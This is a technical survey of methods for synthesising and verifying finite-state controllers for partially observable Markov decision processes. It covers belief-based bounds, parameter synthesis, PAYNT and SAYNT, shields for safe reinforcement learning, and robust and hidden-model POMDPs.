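The model checker needs the complete model to certify an extracted controller. An engineer who has that model could also use it to search for a controller directly, which avoids imitation errors and the guesswork of retraining. Some direct methods can also prove that no policy meets the specification, which cannot be concluded from a failed repair loop.

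### Planning with beliefs

The agent always knows its own belief, so beliefs can serve as the states of a fully observable model, the belief MDP. The five-state example has only four beliefs: the initial one, certainty of being in s₁ after a first move up, the goal and the trap. An ordinary MDP solver finds the value 1, and turning the two blue beliefs into memory nodes gives the two-node controller.

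Most POMDPs have a very large number of beliefs, often infinitely many. Norman, Parker and Zou (2015), in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, therefore compute values only on a finite grid of beliefs, a method they built into PRISM. Any other belief is a weighted average of grid points, and its estimated value is the same weighted average of their values. The estimate is never too low, because averaging amounts to telling the agent which grid point it is at, and extra information cannot lower the best value it can achieve.

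In the earlier example, the agent has one move and starts in one of two look-alike states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Left succeeds in the first state and right in the second. If the grid contains only the two beliefs that are certain, each with value 1, the estimate is 1. Adding the even belief (0.5, 0.5), whose value is 0.5, lowers the estimate to 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8, because (0.8, 0.2) = 0.6 · (1, 0) + 0.4 · (0.5, 0.5). Unlike a trained network, this calculation provides an upper bound, proving that no policy can succeed with probability above 0.8, however much memory it has.

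*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that PRISM then evaluates the policy obtained from the grid, which gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are too far apart, the user can refine the grid, but its size soon becomes a problem. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, the grid has about 20 million points for 20 look-alike states and about 63 billion for 50.

Point-based methods reduce computation by concentrating on beliefs the agent can reach. In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) extend these methods to LTL. They form the product of the POMDP and the Rabin automaton, mark the states in accepting end components as success states, and use an existing planner, SARSOP, to maximise the probability of reaching a success state.

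SARSOP stores its lower bound as a set of vectors, each listing one plan's success probability from every state. (The literature calls them α-vectors, but they are unrelated to the action rule α.) In the five-state example, "down" has the vector (0, 1, 0) for s₀, s₁ and s₂, while "up, then down" has (1, 1, 1). A plan's value at a belief is the average of its vector's entries, weighted by the belief, so a vector computed at one belief also gives a lower bound at every other belief.

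The number of states alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. For a RockSample model with 12,545 states, Bouton and colleagues needed 87 seconds to show that the best probability of collecting a good rock, avoiding bad ones and reaching the exit was about 0.98. For a drone model with only 2,402 states, the computation ran for three and a half hours and hit the memory limit before reaching the desired precision. The drone must track another agent outside its field of view, so its beliefs spread over many states.

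### Two gaps in the point-based bounds

The success states come from the underlying MDP, where the agent observes the state. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) show in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* that this can be too optimistic. In their example, the agent has to keep returning to certain states but may not know which of two states it is in. The action needed in one state leads to a trap from the other. Both count as success states because an agent that observed the state would succeed with certainty, but an agent that cannot tell them apart has no safe way to continue. The computed lower bound can then exceed the true probability. The formula ¬X U G avoids this problem because its success state is the goal itself.

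Zhou and colleagues instead count a set of possible states toward the lower bound only if a single policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 from every state in the set. Whether such a policy exists depends on which states are possible, not on how likely they are, so there are finitely many sets to check. The bound is sound, but n states with the same observation can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets.

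The other gap concerns discounting. Planners such as SARSOP normally multiply the value of a goal reached after n steps by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* that the planner's upper bound may then lie below the true probability of reaching the goal. On a navigation grid where the true optimum is about 0.78, SARSOP with γ = 0.95 returned lower and upper bounds of 0.028 and 0.049. With γ = 0.99999 it came within about 0.001 of the optimum in under a second, but on a refuelling task the same setting left bounds of 0.20 and 0.98.

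Bouton and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes the bias but also the guarantee that the search converges. Suppose an agent can either wait, which leaves its belief unchanged, or act and succeed with probability 0.6. If the upper bound starts at 1, the update values waiting at 1 and computes max(1, 0.6) = 1 every time, so the bound never improves.

The algorithm of Ho and colleagues therefore occasionally resets the upper bounds of explored beliefs to their lower bounds and recomputes them. It keeps the old upper bounds only at the edge of the explored region. In the waiting example, an update from 0 gives max(0, 0.6) = 0.6, which is correct and does not change with further updates. On a four-by-four grid, the algorithm's lower and upper bounds met at 0.928, while PRISM's were 0.21 and 1.

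Ho and colleagues prove that the lower bound converges to the optimum if some finite-memory policy is optimal. They do not prove convergence for the upper bound, and in some models it would fall only after infinitely many beliefs. On the largest refuelling task, the bounds were still 0.328 and 0.999 after 32,000 beliefs.

### Solving for the controller's probabilities

Junges and colleagues use parameter synthesis, which does not require beliefs. They fix the number of memory nodes and treat every probability in α and δ as an unknown parameter. States with the same observation share parameters because the controller cannot treat them differently. The transition probabilities of the induced Markov chain are then polynomials in these parameters, and each valid choice of values gives a controller of the chosen size.

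For a memoryless controller in the five-state example, one parameter is enough. Let p be the probability of going up on blue. The probabilities of reaching the goal satisfy

v(s₀) = p · v(s₁)
v(s₁) = p · v(s₁) + (1 − p)
v(s₂) = p.

The second equation gives (1 − p) · v(s₁) = 1 − p. If p < 1, dividing by 1 − p gives v(s₁) = 1, so the average over the start states is again (1 + 2p)/3. This meets the target of 0.9 when 0.85 ≤ p < 1. At p = 1 we cannot divide, and the least solution is v(s₁) = 0.

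| Probability p of going up | Probability of reaching the goal | Average number of moves needed in s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.333 | never leaves |

The controller uses randomness in place of memory here, but it takes longer as a result. The closer p is to 1, the longer it stays in s₁. Its probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to 1.

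The value drops suddenly at p = 1 because the transition from s₁ to the goal disappears. Tools for parameter synthesis usually rule out such changes by requiring every transition that depends on a parameter to keep a positive probability. They can then work out in advance which states can reach the goal, and they never divide by zero. Junges and colleagues proved that, for specifications of the form P>λ(¬X U G), this restriction never rules out every satisfying controller. When a transition disappears, the value can jump down but not up, so if the value of a controller on the boundary exceeds λ, the value of some controller just inside it does too.

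The strict inequality rules out the two-node controller, which reaches the goal with probability exactly 1 only because it never goes down in node 0. Some tools go further and require every probability to be at least some fixed ε. With ε = 0.2, p cannot exceed 0.8, so the best memoryless value is 0.867 and the search cannot reach the target of 0.9.

To find good parameter values, Junges and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which moves many trial points towards the best values found so far, and a method that solves a series of convex approximations. To show that no suitable values exist, they use parameter lifting. This method sets a range for each parameter and allows a different value from that range in every state, which turns the chain into an MDP that is easy to solve. For p between 0.1 and 0.8, the best value in s₀ and s₂ is 0.8, and s₁ succeeds whatever the value of p, so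 no controller in this range can exceed 0.867. Such a bound covers only controllers with the chosen number of nodes, so a larger controller might still do better.

The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of nodes. On a slippery grid with 17 states, a one-node controller has 3 parameters and an eight-node controller has 255. Both solvers found nearly optimal controllers with four nodes, but neither found one with eight nodes within 30 minutes. Nearly optimal eight-node controllers do exist, since adding four unused nodes to a nearly optimal four-node controller produces one.

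### Ruling out many controllers at once

There are only finitely many deterministic controllers of each size. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) searches these sets with the tool PAYNT, which rules out whole families of controllers without checking each one.

In the five-state example, PAYNT would start with the family of two memoryless controllers, "up" and "down". It first drops the rule that look-alike states must receive the same action. The best policy for the resulting MDP goes up from s₀ and s₂ and down from s₁, with value 1. This value is above the 0.9 threshold, so PAYNT cannot rule out the whole family. The policy breaks the rule at "blue", so PAYNT splits the family there. Both parts have value 1/3 and fail, which proves that a controller that cannot randomise needs memory to reach 0.9.

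PAYNT then adds a second node. When the controller sees blue in either node, it can go up or down and move to either node next, so there are four options per node and 16 controllers in total. Suppose PAYNT tries a controller that goes down on blue in node 0 and remains in node 0. The runs from s₀ and s₂ end in the trap after one step, so the value is at most 1/3, whatever the controller does in node 1. PAYNT can therefore discard all four controllers with this entry for node 0. Unlike the critical states in the repair loop, this counterexample proves that controllers PAYNT has not examined will also fail.

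If the search is exhaustive, PAYNT proves which deterministic controller of a given size is best. For models with many observations, however, Andriushchenko and colleagues use shortcuts that may discard good controllers, so failing to find a better controller does not prove that none exists.

The number of candidate controllers grows very quickly with memory. In *Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) describe a small POMDP whose belief MDP has nine states and is trivial to solve. The best controller needs three nodes, and PAYNT has to search among about 20 billion candidates. It needs only 545 model-checking queries, 105 to find the best controller and 440 to prove that no other is better.

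They also give an example of the opposite, another small POMDP in which always taking the same action is optimal and reaches the target in four steps on average. PAYNT finds this controller in under a second. The belief MDP is infinite, though, and after Storm explores 1,000 beliefs, its controller still needs about 4.1 steps.

Their tool SAYNT alternates between the two methods:

1. PAYNT searches for a good controller for 60 seconds.
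2. Storm explores beliefs for 10 seconds. Wherever it stops, it assumes that the agent switches to PAYNT's controller. From belief b and node n, that controller succeeds with probability Σₛ b(s) · v(s, n), and Storm picks the best node.
3. Storm's policy becomes a controller with one node for each explored belief, plus the nodes of PAYNT's controller.
4. PAYNT resumes its search, trying the actions in Storm's policy first. If that policy uses three different actions on the same observation, PAYNT allows three nodes there.

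On a model designed to make both methods perform poorly, Storm alone reached 18,870 steps and PAYNT alone reached 8,223, where fewer is better. Storm reached 6,471 steps with PAYNT's controller as a fallback, and the full loop found the optimum of 4,805.

SAYNT gives no upper bound on what other policies could achieve, so its results usually don't show whether a better policy exists. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, it reached 0.667 on the large navigation grid after 33 minutes, while their own algorithm proved in 33 seconds that the optimum was about 0.78. On one drone model, SAYNT found the better policy, with 0.890 against 0.884. Hudák and colleagues say they train a network instead because the numbers of beliefs and possible controllers are large.

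### Asking a planner for one action at a time

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use Angluin's L\* algorithm, as Weiss and colleagues did for recurrent networks, but they query a planner instead of a network. For each history queried, the planner simulates possible futures and returns an action. L\* builds a finite-state controller from these actions, and Storm checks it. If the check fails, the tool searches the failing runs for a history where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and L\* uses that history to correct the controller. This method avoids both listing controllers and computing a complete belief policy.

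The procedure is certain to succeed if the planner's policy meets the specification and is equivalent to some finite-state controller. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the policy is equivalent to such a controller.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy avoids all bad states forever with probability above a given threshold, then some deterministic finite-state controller does too. Checking all controllers with one node, then all with two, and so on, would therefore eventually find a suitable one if it exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and only an upper bound on the probability that any policy can achieve, such as one from the belief methods, could show that there is no suitable controller.

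## What the guarantee covers

Carr and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for an extracted controller does not directly carry over to the network. Extraction usually relies on a finite number of simulated runs, and two policies that choose the same actions after every history in those runs can still act differently after other histories.

Suppose a warning light comes on in one run out of 100,000, and the agent must then stop. The controller stops, but the network drives on into an obstacle. If a run takes 50 steps, Lexpop's million recorded steps make about 20,000 runs, and the chance that the light comes on in none of them is 0.82. The data will therefore probably not show that the two policies differ. The model checker covers the runs where the light comes on and correctly certifies that the controller never crashes, but the network still crashes in one run out of 100,000.

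Rare disagreements between the network and the controller have little effect on a specification such as P≥0.9(φ). The two policies produce the same runs with the same probabilities until they first act differently, so their probabilities of satisfying φ differ by at most ε, the probability that a run reaches a history where they disagree. If the controller has a certified value of 0.95 and ε is at most 0.05, the network also meets the 0.9 bound.

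The value of ε is unknown. If the policies agree throughout n fresh runs, ε is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, but this is a statistical estimate, not a proof. It can't verify that the agent never crashes. It also can't bound the expected cost, because one run in 100,000 with a very high cost can dominate the average.

In practice, a controller copied from a network also tends to differ from it slightly almost everywhere. If the two policies choose different actions with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance that they differ at least once in 600 steps is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.45. A certified probability of 0.95 for the controller would then guarantee only about 0.5 for the network.

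Deploying the extracted controller instead of the network makes the guarantee apply to the policy in use, but extraction can reduce performance. On a drone model with 520,000 states, Hudák and colleagues measured a success probability of 0.61 for the network in simulation and verified 0.58 for the small controller from their Gumbel-softmax method. The loss can be much larger when one controller has to work for many models. Later training also becomes less convenient, because every update requires a new extraction and a new check.

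### Blocking the network's unsafe actions

An engineer who wants to keep the network can instead filter its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines deep reinforcement learning with a shield, a program that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The shield needs no information about the network's weights or hidden state.

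It keeps track of the belief support, the set B of states the agent could currently be in. After action a and observation z′, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : O(s′) = z′ and T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B}.

The shield tracks the set of states the system could currently be in. Updating this set resembles the belief update, but it uses only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. A set is winning if some policy, given only that the current state is in the set, avoids all bad states with certainty and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is also winning.

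In the five-state example, the agent's initial set of possible states is {s₀, s₁, s₂}. "Down" could lead into the trap, so the shield blocks it. "Up" leads either to the goal or to {s₁}, from which the agent can still win, so the shield allows it. The imitating network, which went down first with probability 1/3, must now go up. At {s₁} the shield allows both actions, since going up again does no harm.

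A network that always goes up would stay in s₁ forever and never reach the goal. The shield alone therefore guarantees only that the agent avoids bad states and dead ends. To guarantee that it reaches the goal, Carr and colleagues also assume that the policy is fair: if it visits a situation infinitely often, it takes every allowed action there infinitely often. A long short-term memory network with a softmax output is fair if the agent draws its actions at random from that output, because the network's bounded hidden values keep every action's probability above some minimum. It may not be fair if the agent always takes the most probable action.

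Computing a shield requires a finite model, but not its probabilities. The guarantee of avoiding bad states holds even if the model contains transitions that do not exist in reality, as long as it includes every transition that does. (The sentence introducing this theorem in the paper reverses the condition, but the formal definition is correct.) The guarantee of reaching the goal requires the exact set of transitions, because a path to the goal that exists only in the model could make a dead end appear winning.

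Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks and computed each shield within a few minutes. They report violations for agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Over 5,000 episodes, agents without a shield violated the safety requirement 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times in the evaluation afterwards, while agents with a shield never violated it. Giving the agent the set of possible states as an extra input helped it learn in some tasks but did not make it safe.

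They also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Switching it off abruptly led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. Phasing it out gradually reduced these to 27 and 5, so the network had learned most of what the shield enforced, but the guarantee holds only while the shield is on.

Shields also make some tasks easier to learn. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In a task where the agent has to get past a faster robot, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal only from 1 to 8 per cent, and it barely improved the trained policy. The collisions it prevented there were already very unlikely.

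If every possible accident is unacceptable, there may be no shield. In the earlier one-move example, left succeeds with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Neither is certain to succeed, so the starting set is not winning and no shield exists, even though "always left" would meet a requirement to succeed with probability at least 0.8.

### The certificates side by side

The methods of Hosseini and colleagues certify the network without any filter, but for a different kind of environment:

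| | Finite-state controller | Recurrent network alone | Recurrent network with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | finite POMDP with known probabilities | nondeterministic, possibly with infinitely many states | finite POMDP with known transitions, probabilities not needed |
| What the proof establishes | the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, or an expected cost | every run satisfies an LTL formula | the agent never enters a bad state and reaches the goal with probability 1 |
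| Time horizon | unlimited | a fixed number of steps, or unlimited if the search finds a suitable proof | unlimited, with no deadline for reaching the goal |
| Main assumptions | the probabilities are correct | network and environment are piecewise linear, and the model includes every possible next state | the model includes every real transition; for the goal, it has no others and the policy is fair |

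The first column applies whether the controller comes from a network or from a direct search. It is the only one that covers a requirement such as P≥0.9(φ) when some runs fail, and it depends most on exact numbers.

Small errors in the model's probabilities can add up. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and the model gives each step a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. The probability of success is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which meets a required minimum of 0.9. If the true chance of failure is 0.11 per cent, the probability of success is about 0.896 and the agent violates the specification. The model checker's result is still correct for the model, but an engineer who estimated the chance of failure from past data is unlikely to know it to within 0.01 percentage points.

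### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

A robust POMDP gives a range for each transition probability. For example, T(s′ | s, a) may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, as long as the probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. A policy's robust value is its value under the worst model within these ranges, so a certificate for the robust value covers every such model.

For a fixed controller, robust dynamic programming computes such a bound. With expected costs, it repeatedly updates

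V(s, n) = c(s, n) + max over P of Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′),

where c(s, n) is the expected cost of the next action and P ranges over the permitted probabilities. Finding the maximum is easy for intervals. One gives each successor its minimum probability and then assigns the rest to the most expensive successors first. If an action leads to a state with remaining cost 10 with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise to one with remaining cost 2, the worst case is 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · 2 = 5.2.

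This calculation sets the probabilities separately for each pair (s, n), which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose three positions A, B and C look alike, and the agent starts in A. Pressing a button in A moves the agent to B with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise leaves it in A. Pressing the button in B always moves the agent to C. A controller presses the button twice and then tries to open a door, which works only in B.

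This works only if the first press leaves the agent in A and the second moves it to B, so the probability of success is (1 − p) · p, which is at least 0.24 for every fixed p in the range. But the controller makes its two presses in different memory nodes, so robust dynamic programming uses p = 0.6 for the first press and p = 0.4 for the second, which gives 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. This bound is valid but lower than necessary. If p could change between presses, 0.16 would be the correct value.

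Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, prove that the calculation is always on the safe side in this way. They use it in RFSCNet, an algorithm that alternates between training a recurrent network and looking for the model in which its controller does worst:

1. Choose a POMDP within the intervals, initially one near the middle.
2. Compute a supervision policy for it, which chooses actions from the belief.
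3. Simulate 256 runs of this policy and train the network to imitate its choices.
4. Group the network's hidden states into at most nine memory nodes and extract a controller.
5. Compute a bound on the controller's worst-case cost with robust dynamic programming, and keep the controller if it is the best so far.
6. Use a linear program to choose a bad model for this controller, then return to step 2.

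The supervision policy in step 2 applies the QMDP rule to the belief, whereas Carr and colleagues' expert had access to the state. In the five-state example, this policy always goes up first, and the network can learn to do the same. The fast-informed bound, an alternative that takes more computation, accounts for the next observation, but Galesloot and colleagues found no major difference in the results.

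Like Lexpop's Gumbel-softmax method, RFSCNet fills in every entry of the controller's table by running the network for one step from each memory node with each observation.

The linear program in step 6 has one unknown, T(s′ | s, a), for each transition, so the probabilities are the same in every memory node. It maximises

Σ T(s′ | s, a) · α(a | n, O(s)) · δ(n′ | n, O(s)) · V(s′, n′),

summed over all states, nodes and actions, with V taken from step 5. Since V is a success probability in the button example, the program minimises there instead. The part of the sum that depends on p is 0.4 + 0.6p, so it picks p = 0.4, for which the controller succeeds with probability 0.24. That happens to be a worst case. In general the choice is a heuristic, because the sum gives every pair of state and node equal weight, however rarely the controller visits it. A poor choice affects only the next round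 of training and not the bound from step 5.

Galesloot and colleagues tested RFSCNet on an aircraft collision problem and three grid tasks. In the aircraft problem, the probabilities that the pilot responds and that the other aircraft changes direction lie between 0.6 and 0.8. On the grids, an agent that tries to move one cell moves further with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the median worst-case cost over 20 runs, where lower is better. The methods in the last two columns use the same bottleneck extraction and supervision policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of choosing bad models.

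| Task | Lower limit, from an agent that sees the state | RFSCNet with clustering | RFSCNet with a bottleneck | Training on the middle model only, with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 103.30 | 102.95 | 105.91 |
| Avoid | 18.05 | 18.51 | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 31.19 | 37.61 | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 16.99 | 56.20 | 79.71 | 110.47 |

Choosing bad models helped a great deal on Intercept and a little on Aircraft. On Avoid and Evade, the network did better when it trained only on the middle model. Galesloot and colleagues also compared the clustering version with training on other fixed models and on a new random model in each round. RFSCNet beat all of these on Aircraft and Intercept. On Avoid, training on the upper limits was slightly better, but the other alternatives did very badly. The main reason to search for bad models is therefore reliability, since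 nobody knows in advance which fixed model will work.

Another baseline, sequential convex programming, optimises a controller's probabilities directly. With three nodes, it did best on Intercept, where an agent has to gather information and the QMDP rule is weak. RFSCNet did better on the other three tasks. The robust check is slow. With the bottleneck and the fast-informed bound, RFSCNet took almost three hours on Aircraft, compared with about 42 minutes for training on the middle model.

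In the aircraft problem, every action costs 1 and a crash costs 100 more, so a certified cost bound of 103 does not show how often the aircraft collide. An engineer who needs a limit on collisions would have to check that probability separately. The intervals also don't cover transitions missing from the model. RFSCNet requires each interval to start above zero and keeps all other transitions at zero, so the certificate doesn't apply if one of those other transitions can occur.

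### A finite set of possible models

Intervals describe some kinds of uncertainty poorly. Suppose an obstacle stands in one of three places and never moves. With separate intervals for each state, the worst case can include an obstacle in all three places at once. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the possible models in a hidden-model POMDP, which is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. One of them is the true model throughout a run, but the agent isn't told which. A policy's robust value is its value in the worst of these POMDPs.

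In the small example with the three obstacle positions, a controller optimised for any one position hits the obstacle at least once on average in another. A controller with two memory nodes can use its observations to work out where the obstacle is, and it hits the obstacle with probability at most 0.02, whichever model is true. This certificate requires no estimate of how likely each model is, but it does not cover a fourth position.

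Optimising the average over the models, instead of the worst case, can produce a controller that always fails in one of them. Suppose an agent moves once, and left succeeds only in the first model while right succeeds only in the second. If it goes left with probability x, its two success probabilities are x and 1 − x. Their average is 0.5 for every x, so always going left scores as well as any other choice, even though it always fails in the second model. The robust value is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is highest at x = 0.5 and is 0 for any controller that cannot randomise.

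Galesloot and colleagues' method, rFPG, improves a controller by gradient ascent. The user doesn't have to supply the number of nodes, which rFPG estimates by first solving a few of the models. It then repeats two steps:

1. Find the model in which the current controller does worst.
2. Adjust the probabilities in α and δ by ten gradient steps that improve the controller in that model.

Improving a controller for one model can make it worse for another. In the left-or-right example with x = 0.6, the worst model is the one where the agent should go right. If a step lowers x to 0.45, the robust value rises from 0.4 to 0.45, but the other model is now the worst. Another step of the same size takes x back to 0.6. With smaller and smaller steps, x approaches 0.5. On larger problems, rFPG is not guaranteed to find the best controller, so it returns the best one it has checked.

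Checking the models one by one would be slow because a set may contain more than 100,000, but many models behave the same way in a given state. If one of the three models has an obstacle in a cell, there are only two cases for that cell, obstacle or no obstacle. Galesloot and colleagues merge identical transitions and use PAYNT to search the combined model. Earlier, PAYNT searched for a good controller for a fixed environment. Here, the controller is fixed and PAYNT searches for an environment in which it does badly. The search gives the exact robust value and a model that attains it.

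The methods compared with rFPG either solve ten sampled models separately or combine them into one model with a random start. On a set of 12,000 obstacle models, rFPG reached a robust value of −206, while the best alternative reached −230. On the largest set, with about 131,000 models, the best alternative was 36 per cent behind. On two of the smaller sets, however, at least one alternative did better than rFPG, and rFPG itself did better when it trained on ten models instead of all of them.

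### Robust Lexpop

Computing rFPG's gradient requires going through the whole state space, which is slow for large models. Hudák and colleagues therefore extended Lexpop to hidden-model POMDPs. Lexpop trains a recurrent network on several models, usually six at first, then extracts a controller and uses PAYNT to find the model in which that controller does worst. It adds that model to the training set and continues training the same network.

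Unlike rFPG, Lexpop keeps training on the earlier models. It runs 256 simulations in parallel and gives each model 0.4 times as many as the model added after it. When the set contains several models, about 60 per cent of the simulations use the newest and 24 per cent use the one before it. Training therefore concentrates on the network's latest weakness but still includes some practice on the earlier ones.

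Hudák and colleagues ran each of the two methods ten times, allowing an hour per run. The table shows the interquartile mean of the robust values, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the runs. Higher values are better throughout.

| Set of models | States (largest model) | Number of models | rFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
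| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

rFPG is better on the two sets with the smallest models, and Lexpop on the others. On avoid, the lead is statistically significant only for Alergia. The number of states matters more here than the number of models: rFPG copes well with 12,000 small models but not with 400 large ones.

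In the two most lopsided results, on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, rFPG had less memory than Lexpop. Hudák and colleagues restricted rFPG to one node because it could not finish its first iteration with more, while Lexpop's controllers had between 5 and 10 nodes on average. The results show what each method could do on these problems within an hour, but not how good rFPG's controllers would be with the same amount of memory and enough time.

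The Gumbel-softmax extraction method gave more stable results than Alergia on moving_obstacles because it continues training its existing network in each round, while Alergia starts from scratch.

Both groups tested whether searching for the worst model is better than picking one at random. For rFPG, random selection did almost as well on a set of 140 network models, where a random choice has a fair chance of being useful. On the set of 131,000 models, it produced much worse controllers, whose values fluctuated strongly during training. Hudák and colleagues repeated the test with Lexpop on drone-2-6-1. With random selection, training was unstable, and the extracted controllers' robust values were far below the network's success rates on its training models. Worst-case selection made training more stable, narrowed this gap and raised the robust values considerably.

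## Whether added memory and retraining improve the policy

When a controller fails its check, the repair loop either copies the network with one more memory node or retrains the network on runs that start from critical states. Carr and colleagues tested both repairs in 2021, and the controllers improved in both cases. The cause is less clear because their experiments often changed several things at once and their results come from single runs.

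### How much memory is enough

To test the effect of memory, Carr and colleagues limited the controller's number of nodes, ran ten rounds of retraining and recorded the best controller. They repeated this with different limits on three sizes of the navigation task, on RockSample[7,8] and on Grid(10). RockSample[7,8] has eight rocks on a seven-by-seven grid. In Grid(10), the agent starts anywhere on a ten-by-ten grid and recognises only its goal, the top right corner.

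More nodes gave better controllers, but most of the gains ended at six to eight nodes. On Navigation(4), the four-by-four version, they ended at about two nodes. Carr and colleagues attribute this to the small grid, on which the agent can receive fewer different observations.

In RockSample[7,8], a one-node controller cannot remember whether the rock it just checked was good, so the best such controller drills nothing and drives straight to the exit, earning a reward of 10. In the main comparison, which allowed eight nodes, the extracted controller earned 19.53.

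Small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little, because extraction is partly random and Carr and colleagues always used the first controller they extracted. The model checker computes each controller's value exactly, but a second extraction from the same network could give a different controller. Carr and colleagues also report different values for the extracted Navigation(10) controller, 0.90 in their 2020 paper and 0.85 in their 2021 paper, with exactly the same running time.

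More memory can also make the result worse. With the handwritten memory updates that Carr and colleagues used in 2019, the probability of success on Navigation(10) was 0.79 with one node, 0.83 with two and 0.85 with four, but only 0.81 with eight. Extra nodes can in principle go unused, but here an engineer had fixed the memory update in advance, and with eight nodes the network had to learn an action for twice as many combinations of node and observation as with four.

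Sequential convex programming, which optimises a controller's probabilities directly, has a similar problem. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), the paper on RFSCNet, increasing the controller from three nodes to nine raised its worst-case cost from 37.97 to 39.78 on Evade and from 116.03 to 116.58 on Aircraft. This is probably because more nodes mean more variables, so the optimiser gets stuck in worse local optima. RFSCNet, which learns its memory from data, performed about equally well whatever the maximum number of nodes.

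What the nodes record can matter more than how many there are. In the 2020 paper, a handwritten update with 11 nodes led to an expected cost of 100.21 on Maze(10), where the agent sees only the walls next to it. A five-node controller extracted from the network's own memory had an expected cost of 23.02. The handwritten version was slightly better on the smallest maze, at 4.31 against 4.33, because two nodes are enough for an optimal policy there and the engineer had chosen a suitable structure.

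### What a small controller loses

Hudák and colleagues compared the networks they trained with Lexpop to the controllers they extracted from those networks. The table shows interquartile means over ten runs, and higher values are better. The last three rows are probabilities.

| Model | Network, simulated | Gumbel-softmax controller, 3 nodes | Alergia controller | Alergia's average number of nodes |
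|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.52 | 20 |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −51.49 | 6 |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −7.70 | −8.07 | 5 |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −13.76 | 11 |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 6 |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 4 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5 |

The Gumbel-softmax controllers all have three nodes because Hudák and colleagues set the limit at three. The finding is that three nodes were enough to come within about 1 to 5 per cent of the network's value on every model. Alergia's controllers had more nodes but lost almost 10 per cent on the two network models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, since the two methods differ in many other ways. Measuring value at different node limits would isolate it, but Hudák and colleagues kept the limit fixed in these runs.

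The comparison slightly favours the controllers on the three probability tasks because the simulation counts unfinished runs as failures, whereas the model checker has no time limit. The true loss may therefore be a little larger than the table shows.

Extraction is harder when one controller has to work for many models, because its memory must help determine both where it is and which model it is in. On avoid-large, a set of 7,056 models, the gap between network and controller grew as the network improved. Such a gap can arise because the controller imitates the network badly, or because it does well on the models used for training but badly on the worst model in the whole set. Hudák and colleagues also simulated the controllers on the training models alone to distinguish these two causes.

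Hudák and colleagues then removed the layers that force the imitating Gumbel-softmax network's memory into a limited number of nodes, and let the network pass a continuous hidden state from step to step. On the training models, this version performed as well as the original policy. They conclude that the lost value comes from the limit on memory and not from the training process.

The test shows that the recorded runs contain enough information to imitate the policy well. But removing the layers lifted both the ten-node limit on the memory and the requirement that it be discrete. The training might also fail to find a good ten-node controller even if one exists. Repeating the extraction with 20 or 50 nodes would help tell these explanations apart.

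Results on another set, moving_obstacles, suggest that a higher node limit would not always help. The controllers' robust values also fell well short of the network's performance on its training models there, but the Gumbel-softmax controllers used an average of only 5.2 of their ten nodes.

### Ten rounds of retraining

To test retraining, Carr and colleagues ran the loop for ten rounds on Navigation(5), RockSample[4,4], and Slippery(5), which is the shuttle task on a five-by-five grid. After each round, they recorded the controller's value and the number of critical states. The number of critical states fell as the value rose, and little changed after the eighth round. Their 2019 paper shows the same pattern for navigation on a six-by-six grid.

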